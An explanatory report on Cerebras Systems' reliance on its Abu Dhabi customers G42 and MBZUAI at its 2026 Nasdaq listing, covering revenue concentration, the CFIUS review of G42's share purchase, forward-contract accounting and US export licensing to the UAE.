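# Cerebras's dependence on customers in the United Arab Emirates at its 2026 stock market listing

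## What Cerebras sells and how dependence on a few customers is measured

Cerebras Systems is a Californian company that designs computers for artificial intelligence. When it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in May 2026, two related customers in Abu Dhabi had supplied 86 percent of its revenue for the previous year. According to its final prospectus, the disclosure document for buyers of the new shares, 62 percent came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and 24 percent from the technology group G42 (Cerebras, 2026). Cerebras was also becoming dependent on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which accounted for most of the revenue it had under contract for later years.

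### The product and the two lines of revenue

Chipmakers normally print many processors on one silicon wafer, then cut it up. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and uses it as a single processor, which it calls the Wafer-Scale Engine. The current WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, is 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip, and has 900,000 computing cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. Its size is meant to increase speed, because AI work constantly moves data between cores and memory, and data moves far faster within one piece of silicon than between separate chips. Flaws were the old obstacle to making chips this large, since every wafer has some and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. Cerebras builds in spare cores and routes around the bad ones, although *Cerebras files for IPO*, from Tom's Hardware, still describes such chips as "notoriously hard to yield".

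Each processor sits inside a CS-3, a system with its own power supply, cooling and networking, and customers can link many CS-3s into one supercomputer. They use the machines to teach AI models from data (training) and to run the finished models to get answers (inference). Cerebras sold its first systems for installation on customers' premises and added a cloud service for inference only in August 2024.

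Hardware is still the larger source of revenue, at $358.4 million in 2025, or 70 percent of the total. Cerebras records the full price of a machine as revenue at once, when control passes to the customer. This is usually on shipment or delivery, but if the contract includes installation and testing, it is when the customer accepts the working system.

Cloud and other services brought in $151.6 million in 2025. Some of these customers rent dedicated capacity and pay for it whether or not they use it, while others pay by the token, a fragment of text that language models process or generate. The total also includes revenue from software support contracts of one to five years, operating machines that customers own, and building custom models. Cerebras spreads almost all of this revenue over the period in which it provides the service, and recorded only $2.2 million at a single date.

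Cerebras's "cloud and other services" line shares customers with its machine sales. Services revenue grew by 94 percent in 2025, which Cerebras attributes first to services and support for machines it had already sold to G42 and MBZUAI, and then to demand for cloud inference in the second half of the year. If a customer stops buying machines, services revenue will therefore also fall in time.

| Year | Total revenue | Growth on previous year | Gross margin |
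|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | – | 12% |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 220% | 33% |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 269% | 42% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 76% | 39% |

Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the machines and services. Revenue rose roughly twentyfold in three years, but with so few large buyers, that growth is weak evidence of broad demand. Cerebras reports that its ten largest customers of 2025 raised their combined spending by about 80 percent within a year of first buying. Two customers made up 86 percent of revenue, so that figure probably reflects mostly their spending.

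### The two Abu Dhabi customers

G42, short for Group 42 Holding, is a technology group with businesses in cloud infrastructure, energy, finance, health care and security. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns part of G42. The fund did not disclose the size of its stake, and it transferred two information technology companies to G42 as part of the deal, Hit 96.7 reported in *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Mubadala's shareholder is the Government of Abu Dhabi, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*.

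American investors also own shares in G42. The private equity firm Silver Lake took a seat on G42's board when it invested, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office describes Microsoft as a minority shareholder in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. It is fair to call G42 "state-backed", but these holdings do not show that it is "state-owned".

MBZUAI is an AI research university that Abu Dhabi founded as a graduate school, according to Digitalisation World's *Abu Dhabi establishes the world's first graduate level AI university*. Its board dates from 2019, and a UAE government minister chaired it until early 2025. It is less clear who pays for the university today. The official account of a visit by the UAE President, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President visits Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes praise for the leadership's "ongoing support".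 That support probably includes money, but the phrase does not show whose budget covers a nine-figure purchase of computers.

Control is easier to trace than funding. In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon, acting under the President's directives, appointed a new board of nine trustees, whose names appear in MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). So the chairman of one customer chose the board of the other. Four of the nine trustees also sit on G42's board:

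- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the university's board, runs Mubadala and heads the government agency that advises the President on policy.
- Jassem Al Zaabi was chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance when Silver Lake invested in G42.
- Peng Xiao is G42's chief executive.
- Martin Edelman is a director of G42.

The same four people sit on the board of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO Lisa Su joins board of Arabian AI university*. Another trustee, Lisa Su, runs AMD, a chipmaker that Cerebras lists among its competitors.

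Cerebras states in its accounts that G42 and MBZUAI are related parties with respect to each other. Under US accounting rules, the term covers parties linked by ownership, control or significant influence. The shared directors and common appointing authority would fit that definition, though it is an inference that the company meant these ties. For a shareholder, the 62 percent and the 24 percent belong together because the same few people have a say in both customers' buying decisions. Two unrelated customers would give some protection, since one might keep buying when the other stopped.

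### Three measures of concentration

Customer concentration is the share of a company's business that comes from one customer or a few. Cerebras's accounts allow three measures of it, which can differ for the same year.

*Share of revenue* is a customer's part of the sales booked during the year. Cerebras names every customer that reaches 10 percent.

*Share of receivables* is the percentage of customers' unpaid bills at year-end that one customer owes. It depends heavily on payment terms, because a customer that pays in advance can provide most of the revenue but owe little at year-end. Some Cerebras customers pay in advance, while others are billed afterwards and typically pay within a year. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed 78 percent of the total and G42 less than 10 percent, although G42 had provided about a quarter of the year's revenue.

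*Share of backlog* is a customer's share of the revenue that is under contract but not yet earned. This revenue, listed in the accounts as "remaining performance obligations", totaled $24.6 billion at the end of 2025. Cerebras excludes contracts of a year or less from the total. It also generally sells hardware through individual purchase orders, without obliging the customer to order again. A customer that buys every year without a long contract can therefore be vital to the company but make up little of its backlog.

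The measures can give very different results. Suppose a small computer maker has three customers. A hospital receives $70 million of machines during the year, pays for most of them in advance, and has a $100 million maintenance contract still to run. A bank receives $30 million of machines in December and has paid for only a fifth of them by the end of the year. An airline has received nothing yet but has signed a contract to rent $900 million of computing capacity over the coming years.

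| Customer | Revenue this year | Unpaid bills at year-end | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $70 million (70%) | $6 million (20%) | $100 million (10%) |
| Bank | $30 million (30%) | $24 million (80%) | none |
| Airline | none | none | $900 million (90%) |

A company's dependence on a customer can be measured by that customer's share of revenue, receivables or backlog. Losing the customer that brings in the most revenue would make it hard to repeat this year's sales. A default by the customer that owes the most would cost the company money it has already counted as revenue, and a cancellation by the customer with the largest backlog could remove most of its expected growth. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI was Cerebras's largest customer by revenue and receivables, while OpenAI was the largest by backlog but had not yet generated any revenue under its new contract.

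Cerebras also reports revenue by region, but these figures are a poor guide to dependence because it assigns revenue by the customer's billing address. For 2024 it reported only $7.6 million for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, although G42 alone supplied 85 percent of its $290.3 million in revenue. Nearly all of G42's purchases must have carried a US billing address. The regional figure jumped to $322.2 million in 2025, largely because billing addresses changed rather than because Cerebras suddenly moved into the Gulf.

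### Why concentration matters to a shareholder

The most obvious risk is lost sales. Without G42 and MBZUAI, Cerebras would have had about $71 million of revenue in 2025, which is less than its 2023 revenue and less than a third of its 2025 research and development spending. Tom's Hardware calls the company's growth fragile because it depends on a handful of large projects, while AMD and Nvidia tend to have many repeat customers.

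Cerebras says both customers also made substantial advance payments, which helped fund production. In 2024 customer deposits rose by $640.3 million and operations brought in $452.0 million of cash, so without the deposits operations would have used cash. In 2025 deposits fell by $285.9 million and operations used $10.1 million. Such payments are a benefit of having large, rich customers, and a young hardware company might struggle to build at volume without them. But if purchase orders do not follow, the customer can demand back any part of a deposit that Cerebras has not already paid to suppliers.

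Cerebras acknowledges that the purchasing power of some large customers has let them ask for better prices and contract terms, and it expects this to reduce its gross margin in the near term. The company attributes the fall in margin from 42 to 39 percent in 2025 mainly to data centre costs, so the fall is not good evidence of this effect. Contract terms may matter as much as price. Some agreements, including OpenAI's, restrict Cerebras from selling certain products and services to the customer's named competitors, which makes it harder to find new customers who would reduce its dependence.

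Cerebras's quarterly revenue is uneven partly because it counts a hardware sale when the customer accepts the system. If a customer accepts a large system on 3 January instead of 30 December, the sale counts in the next year. With many small buyers, such shifts would roughly cancel out, but Cerebras warns that each sale tends to be large relative to its total. It also says that some sales have closed in later quarters than it expected and that others have not happened at all. Much of its spending is fixed in the short run, so a late order reduces profit by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue. A weak quarter may therefore mean that a customer is leaving, or only that a data centre was not ready, and an outside shareholder often cannot tell which.

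The last risk is exposure to the UAE government's decisions. EnterpriseAM, a regional business publication, calls MBZUAI the research anchor of the UAE's AI strategy, and the analyst firm Futurum Group, in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, classes the 86 percent as sovereign risk, meaning risk from the acts of a state. An ordinary corporate customer buys computers when it expects them to pay for themselves. Purchases that serve a national strategy can continue through a bad year for business, which helps Cerebras, but they can also stop when priorities in Abu Dhabi change, even if the machines perform well. The same revenue also depends on the US government, because Cerebras needs its permission to export the systems.

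## G42 as customer and shareholder, and the security review of the first offering, 2023 to October 2025

G42 was a Cerebras shareholder before it was a major customer. In November 2021, one of its affiliates paid about $40.0 million for 1.4 million preferred shares at $27.74 each, roughly 1 percent of the company. G42 did not order its first Cerebras supercomputer until the third quarter of 2023, but it accounted for most of Cerebras's revenue that year.

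When Cerebras first tried to list, it filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 30 September 2024, as companies must before selling shares to the public. The main part of the filing, the prospectus, gives the terms of G42's orders and share purchases in its *Dilution* chapter and the financial discussion that follows. Its *Risk Factors* chapter covers Cerebras's dependence on G42.

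### How G42 came to dominate revenue

G42 first rented cloud computing from Cerebras in the second quarter of 2023. In the next quarter it ordered a supercomputer and signed a framework agreement and a multi-year contract for data centre space and operating services. It ordered two more supercomputers before the end of the year. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* traces the growth in Cerebras's production to this partnership, which the two companies announced in July 2023.

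The machines went into Condor Galaxy, a group of supercomputers that G42 owns and rents out as a cloud service. Cerebras also sold its own customers access through Condor Galaxy, according to its 2024 *Prospectus Summary*. This made G42 a sales channel as well as a buyer, and some of its demand for machines presumably depended on finding users for them. All the systems G42 had ordered by September 2024 were in the United States or due to go there, so they needed no export licence.

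| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from G42 | G42's share | Revenue from all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $8.7 million | $3.7 million | 43% | $5.0 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $70.1 million | $61.4 million | 88% | $8.7 million |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | $119.1 million | 87% | $17.3 million |

The middle row is the difference between Cerebras's full-year and half-year figures. G42 supplied $65.1 million, or 83 percent, in 2023, but the annual share understates how dependent Cerebras had become by December, because G42's share rose to almost 90 percent as soon as it began taking delivery of machines and stayed at that level.

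Hardware was the most concentrated part of the business. In the first half of 2024, G42 bought $101.3 million of hardware, 97 percent of the total, while all other customers together bought about $3 million. G42 accounted for 56 percent of services revenue. Total revenue from other customers more than tripled in a year, from $5.0 million to $17.3 million, but was still small compared with the $77.7 million Cerebras spent on research and development in the same six months.

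The share of Cerebras's receivables owed by its largest debtor also rose, from 43 percent at the end of 2023 to 68 percent by June 2024.

The Next Platform expected Cerebras to have a very good second half of 2024 if G42 kept buying at the rate it seemed inclined to. Revenue in that half was $153.9 million, 13 percent more than in the first half, when it had nearly doubled from the previous six months. G42 still accounted for most of the revenue.

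### The $1.43 billion commitment

In April 2024, G42 agreed to order at least $300 million of machines and services from Cerebras, directly or through an affiliate. It paid the $300 million in May, and Cerebras was to use the money to pay suppliers. If the orders did not follow, G42 could reclaim the unspent money and take over the rights to the parts Cerebras had bought with the rest.

In a larger agreement in May, G42 committed to buy about $1.43 billion of systems, installation and support, or to have a third party buy them, and Cerebras promised it certain prices until the end of 2025. The deadline for paying in advance was 28 February 2025, but delivery, and therefore revenue, could come much later. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* inaccurately describes the agreement as a commitment to purchase the products by March 2025.

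G42 told Cerebras that any third party that took on part of G42's purchase commitment would pay G42 or its affiliates to run the machines, in buildings that they leased. In September 2024 MBZUAI agreed to take $350.0 million of the $1.43 billion and paid that sum in advance. The order gave Cerebras a second large customer on paper, but it reduced what G42 had to buy directly and left the total unchanged. G42 could also expect to operate the equipment.

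G42 itself had placed a $178.7 million order in July. By the time of the filing, the two orders covered about $529 million of the commitment, leaving about $900 million still to be ordered.

The rest probably did not arrive on schedule. Based on their shares of annual revenue, G42 and MBZUAI together brought in roughly $570 million between July 2024 and the end of 2025, well under half of the $1.43 billion. Slow delivery alone could explain that gap, but the fall in customer deposits in 2025 is harder to explain. A further $900 million in advance payments, about twice what the UAE customers contributed to revenue that year, should have raised deposits steeply. G42 probably paid later than the agreement required, paid less, or renegotiated.

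In the first half of 2024 Cerebras also gave G42 a larger discount on hardware in return for a high-volume order at a fixed price, which Cerebras says reduced its gross margin. The overall margin fell to 41.1 percent, from 50.5 percent in the first half of 2023, but mostly because sales had shifted from services to hardware. Services have higher margins, and they had made up most of the much smaller revenue a year earlier. The margin on hardware alone was 36 percent, compared with 20 percent for the whole of 2023, so cheaper components and larger volumes evidently made up for the discount.

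### The planned share purchase and the option

In the same month as the $1.43 billion agreement, G42 contracted to buy 22,851,296 new shares at $14.66 each, for $335.0 million, by 15 April 2025. The price was 47 percent below what it had paid in 2021. Other investors were party to the same agreement, so the low price does not prove that Cerebras was favouring a customer. But G42 had almost a year to pay and would benefit from any rise in Cerebras's value during that time.

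G42, Cerebras's dominant customer, was about to become one of its larger owners. Press reports say only that its resulting stake would exceed 5 percent, but it would probably have been far larger. Cerebras left the exact percentage blank in its filing, as companies do before they set an offering price, but its other figures allow an estimate. It had about 47 million common shares on average in the first half of 2024, and its preferred shares would convert into another 82.9 million. Adding the 22.9 million shares G42 was to buy gives a total of about 153 million, of which the new purchase would be 15 percent. Shares sold in the offering and shares due to employees would have reduced this percentage somewhat.

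Cerebras also agreed to grant G42 an option to buy more shares at 17.5 percent below the market price if G42, or third parties acting at its direction, placed a single order of more than $500 million by the end of 2025. Purchases under the $1.43 billion agreement did not count. G42 could spend up to 10 percent of the value of the qualifying orders on these shares, with the orders capped at $5 billion in total.

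The option was in effect a small extra discount. On a $500 million order, G42 could have spent $50 million on shares worth $60.6 million. The $10.6 million gain is about 2 percent of the order, and the percentage is the same for a $5 billion order. Existing shareholders would have borne the discount through dilution, and it would not have appeared in the price of the machines.

### Why the share purchase went to CFIUS

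The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, whose members include the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Justice. It can recommend that the President block an investment or undo one already completed (Latham & Watkins, *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered 2025*, 2025).

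Any deal that could give a foreigner control of a US business is open to review. A minority stake without control can be too, under the conditions listed in Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024). The company must deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of the following:

- a seat on the board, or the right to send an observer to it
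- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in the company's substantive decisions, other than by voting its shares

Cerebras very likely counts as a critical technology business because its processors need a US licence for export to many countries. Cerebras and G42 filed a joint voluntary notice with CFIUS about G42's planned purchase of Cerebras shares, which were then to carry voting rights.

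CFIUS does not publish its reasoning, but according to the press and members of Congress, its main concern was China. G42 had close ties to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei until it sought a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). To get the investment cleared, G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States in 2024. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, welcomed G42's reduced investment in Chinese companies that year, according to Newsio's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO* (2025).

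The related fear was diversion, where a permitted buyer passes technology on to someone the United States would have refused. G42's machines were in the United States, which made them hard to ship to China, but G42 could still rent them out. The Next Platform noted in 2024 that much depended on who used the capacity in G42's clouds and for what work, and expected the US government to watch closely. A large shareholding could also have let G42 learn how the processors were designed and made. There is no public evidence that G42 passed on any Cerebras technology.

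### What non-voting shares changed

In September 2024, Cerebras and G42 amended their share agreement and asked CFIUS to let them withdraw their notice, arguing that a purchase of non-voting shares was outside its jurisdiction. The draft registration statement that Cerebras (2024) had sent the SEC confidentially on 29 August offered "common stock" on its cover, without specifying a class. The public filing a month later had two classes: Class A, with one vote per share, for the public, and Class N, with no votes. G42 would receive Class N shares if its purchase took place after the listing.

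That argument is sound on control, since an owner without votes cannot elect directors. It is weaker on the conditions for minority stakes, under which G42 would also have had to lack board seats, technical information and influence by means other than voting. The loss of votes also might not have been permanent. Holders of Class N shares could convert them into voting Class A shares at any time, and G42 had promised only to wait until 31 July 2025, so CFIUS could reasonably have asked what would happen after that date.

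G42 also had influence over Cerebras as a customer, whether or not its shares carried votes, because it supplied 87 percent of the company's revenue. If G42 had asked for a technical briefing or a change in product plans, Cerebras would have found it hard to refuse.

The committee was still considering the withdrawal request when Cerebras filed publicly. In October 2024, Reuters sources expected the offering to be postponed, according to *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*, carried by XM. The review was still open when the Biden administration ended. On 25 March 2025, five people familiar with the review told Reuters that the $335 million investment was still the sticking point (*Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake*). Part of the delay was administrative, since Cerebras's executives were also waiting for the White House to fill key posts, according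 to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025).

Six days later, on 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Headlines called this clearance, but the company's phrase could mean either a formal approval or a decision that the committee had no jurisdiction over non-voting shares. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* supports the second reading, saying that the switch to non-voting shares made clearance unnecessary. Either way, the review no longer blocked the purchase, and G42 had two weeks left before its deadline to pay.

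### Whether the review sank the offering

The order of events does not support the direct link that many accounts draw between the review and the failed listing. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025), for example, says Cerebras pulled its prospectus "amid scrutiny from US regulators".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2024 | Cerebras submits its first confidential draft to the SEC |
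| September 2024 | Cerebras and G42 amend the share deal and ask to withdraw their CFIUS notice |
| 30 September 2024 | Cerebras files its registration statement publicly |
| 31 March 2025 | Cerebras announces that it has resolved all issues with CFIUS |
| Week of 29 September 2025 | Cerebras announces a $1.1 billion private funding round |
| 3 October 2025 | Cerebras asks the SEC to withdraw the registration statement |

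The review ended about six months after Cerebras publicly filed for its offering. Cerebras then went another six months without listing before it withdrew the offering. CFIUS was reviewing G42's share purchase rather than the offering itself, but few investors would want to buy into a company while the government might still block or undo the sale of about 15 percent of it.

Cerebras gave almost no reason in its withdrawal request, writing that it did not intend to conduct the proposed offering "at this time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). A few days later, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that the business had changed a great deal since 2024 and that the prospectus needed new financial figures and a new account of strategy, as Motilal Oswal's *Cerebras CEO explains IPO withdrawal, reaffirms public listing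 plans* (2025) reports. Particle.news' *Cerebras Withdraws IPO Filing, Plans to Refile After $1.1 Billion Raise* adds that the changes were in the cloud and inference business.

The explanation is believable but incomplete. The 2024 filing contained results only up to June of that year, before the inference service existed, and Cerebras had never updated it, as Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) points out. But a company can update a registration statement by amending it, so the outdated figures do not explain why Cerebras dropped the offering.

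The most likely additional reason for the withdrawal is that Cerebras had already raised the money privately. A round led by the investment firms Fidelity and Atreides brought in $1.1 billion and valued the company at $8.1 billion. That was more than the $800 million Renaissance Capital had estimated the offering would raise, and Cerebras did not have to defend its dependence on G42 to the public to get it. Feldman had said when the round closed that it would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). Cerebras did list in 2026, but the round surely removed the urgency. *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Withdraws US IPO Plans After $1.1 Billion Funding Round* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that analysts attributed the decision to strategy rather than a weak market for new shares.

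The 2024 filing had two other problems, both unrelated to CFIUS, that a new filing might improve on. Either could have made investors hesitate. One customer supplied nearly all the revenue. Cerebras also disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning faults serious enough that a significant error in its accounts might go unnoticed. It had too few staff with the expertise to account properly for revenue, inventory and share awards.

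The security review delayed the first offering, which Cerebras later abandoned for reasons of its own. The review stopped the company from listing in late 2024, when its figures were fresh, and so helped make the filing obsolete. Without the review, Cerebras might well have gone public a year and a half earlier, at a much lower value and with G42 as almost its only large customer. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) notes that the company never set a price range or a number of shares to sell for the first offering.

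### How the forward contract distorted the accounts

G42's promise to buy shares later at a fixed price was a forward contract. Cerebras recorded its obligation to sell the shares as a liability and revalued it at each reporting date, so a rise in the estimated value of its shares worsened its reported results. If that value rose by $10 a share, from $14.66 to $24.66, Cerebras would still have to hand over 22.9 million shares for $335 million, although they would be worth about $563 million. Its liability would grow by $228.5 million, and it would record a loss of that size without paying out any cash.

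Cerebras reported a net loss of $66.6 million for the first half of 2024, which ended within weeks of the signing, and $30.3 million of that loss came from revaluing the contract. Over the full year, the loss on the contract reached $401.3 million. That corresponds to a rise of about $17.60 in the value of each promised share, which left G42's fixed price of $14.66 well below what the shares were worth.

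In 2025 the effect reversed, and Cerebras recorded a gain of $363.3 million. The company reported net income of $237.8 million for the year, its first profit in these filings.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported net result | –$484.8 million | +$237.8 million |
| Effect of the forward contract | –$401.3 million | +$363.3 million |
| Net result without the contract | –$83.5 million | –$125.5 million |

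Without the forward contract, Cerebras's move from a heavy loss to a healthy profit becomes a loss that grew by half, to $125.5 million in 2025. Its non-GAAP loss that year, which departs from standard US accounting rules by excluding both the contract and share-based pay, was $75.7 million. Share-based pay would account for the difference of about $50 million. The non-GAAP loss is a much better guide to whether sales to the UAE customers covered the company's costs, but share-based pay is a real cost to other shareholders, so the $125.5 million loss is arguably the fairer figure.

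Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) gives net income for 2025 as $87.9 million, rather than $237.8 million. The two figures probably measure different things. When a company has preferred shares that take part in its profits, US accounting rules assign part of the profit to them and the rest to common shareholders. Common shares were about 36 percent of Cerebras's total in mid-2024, and $87.9 million is 37 percent of $237.8 million. This suggests that the smaller figure is the common shareholders' portion. Both figures depend on the same one-off gain.

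### What became of G42's stake

The gain in 2025 is also a clue to what happened to the share purchase. Cerebras's value was rising that year, and the September funding round put it at about twice its 2021 level. A higher share value should have increased the liability and caused another loss. If G42 had paid its $335 million and taken the shares, the liability would have disappeared, but normally without producing a large profit. A gain that reversed nine-tenths of the previous year's loss is hard to explain unless the two companies cancelled the obligation or changed its terms, though a temporary fall in Cerebras's estimated value early in the year might account for some of it.

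This makes the common claim that G42 sold its stake doubtful, or at least imprecise. Semafor reported in December 2025 that G42 was "no longer listed as an investor" in Cerebras and called this a divestment. Neither company had responded to its questions. G42's absence from a list is weak evidence of a sale, because the table of principal stockholders in a US prospectus covers only directors, senior executives and holders of more than 5 percent, and G42's original 1 percent stake would have been too small to qualify. If G42 never completed the $335 million purchase, it had no large holding to sell.

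EnterpriseAM wrote in April 2025 that the investment was "finally going through", but permission to buy the shares does not show that G42 bought them. The press reports don't establish whether G42 ever took the shares it had contracted for, or whether it kept those it bought in 2021. They therefore don't support describing it as either a major shareholder at the listing or a former one that had sold its shares.

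Whether G42 held a large block of Class N shares matters less for control of Cerebras than it would have in 2024. By the May 2026 offering, Cerebras had added a third class of shares, Class B, with 20 votes each. Class B holders were to have about 99.2 percent of the voting power after the listing, while Class N shares still had no vote. A large block of Class N shares would have given G42 a share in Cerebras's profits and growth, but hardly any more influence than it already had as a customer.

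## Export licences and regional war as threats to UAE sales, 2023 to 2026

Cerebras resolved the CFIUS review of G42's share purchase in March 2025, but CFIUS rules only on foreign investment, so the company still needed permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send machines to Abu Dhabi. More than six months later, the export rules for G42 and other foreign buyers of advanced chips were still undefined, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*. Feldman told the outlet that "practical solutions" could reduce the risk of chips reaching China, and that he expected the Trump administration to find a way to approve exports to allies in time.

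G42's early supercomputers stayed in the United States, so Cerebras could sell them without an export licence. When its Abu Dhabi customers want machines installed in the UAE, each sale depends on approval from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It is hard to tell how much of the 86 percent of 2025 revenue from these customers depended on that approval, because Cerebras classifies revenue by billing address, not by where the machines are.

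### How Cerebras gets permission to ship to Abu Dhabi

US export rules sort countries into lettered groups, which help determine whether a product needs a licence. In October 2023, within months of G42's first supercomputer order, BIS announced new licensing requirements for shipping certain semiconductors, including some components of Cerebras systems, to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE was in D:4, a group for countries that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

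A buyer also needs a licence if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a country in group D:5, which includes China, even if the buyer itself is outside the group.

Cerebras applies to BIS for the licence. The company calls the process time-consuming and warns that policy can change while an application is pending. BIS may refuse, or it may grant a licence that is temporary or limits the number of machines. A customer that does not want to wait can turn to a supplier that gets licences faster or does not need them.

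A licence also requires Cerebras and its UAE customers to keep meeting "rigorous security and compliance obligations" meant to prevent diversion and abuse of the technology. Cerebras will have to spend money on staff, processes and equipment to comply. If either side breaks the conditions, BIS can revoke the licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines. Cerebras could also face fines, criminal penalties or the loss of its export privileges, and that loss would affect its customers in other countries too. Cerebras says it cannot guarantee the conduct of customers and other parties outside its control.

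### The licences Cerebras holds

In its 2024 filing, Cerebras reported a licence to sell its older CS-2 systems in the UAE, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. By May 2026, Cerebras had licences to export CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and MBZUAI.

The inclusion of the CS-4 is valuable because it lets Cerebras offer its next machine to the UAE customers as soon as it is ready. AI hardware dates quickly, and a company that had to apply again for every new model might keep its best customers waiting while competitors delivered.

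However, the licences do not oblige anyone to buy. Cerebras's prospectus indicates that shipments were legal in May 2026, but its description of the licences gives no quantity or expiry date.

### US policy from the diffusion rule to the July 2026 rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule sorted countries into tiers with different limits on AI chip exports and set up a programme under which approved buyers could receive the chips. In May, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule.

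This did little to help sales to Abu Dhabi. BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips except for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The UAE was still in D:4. The worldwide requirement also stayed in the regulations, so a later administration could presumably start enforcing it again.

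The United States and the UAE signed a technology cooperation deal covering AI and semiconductors in the same month. No large approval followed until 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements and that BIS would monitor their compliance. It is unclear whether Cerebras systems count towards G42's limit.

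G42 planned to run the chips under its compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it said was approved under US guidelines. Outsiders had little means of judging that framework. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) was still calling for the US government to publish its requirements.

The rule in force since 10 July 2026 went much further, moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5, a group of favoured destinations. That change alone did not free exports of AI chips, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* points out. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only recipients on an approved list.

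| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI systems |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Not needed |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Needed, unless listed separately |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| MBZUAI | Probably needed |

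MBZUAI, the larger of Cerebras's two UAE customers in 2025, is not named on the list. G42 and Core42 are the only UAE commercial entities on it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, and the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile (2026) checked on 26 August still showed only those two. The exemption for government agencies excludes their grantees, and a cautious exporter would not rely on it to supply MBZUAI. The university might argue that it is an agency itself, since Abu Dhabi founded it and Sheikh Tahnoon appoints its trustees.

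G42's exemption may not cover machines it runs for MBZUAI. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so if MBZUAI owns and uses a system in a G42 data centre, Cerebras probably still needs its licence for MBZUAI. The university can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.

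G42's own exemption is temporary. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval like anyone else. That date comes from the rule's text; Egan and colleagues give 10 April. Becoming a US company would presumably mean moving G42's headquarters or legal home, a large step for a group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. If the exemption lapses, Cerebras can use its existing licences, provided they are still valid.

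The rule also has political opponents. BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that shares four board members with G42 and MBZUAI. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the national security risks. BIS made the rule without public notice or comment, which the law allows for export controls, and a future administration could withdraw it just as quickly.

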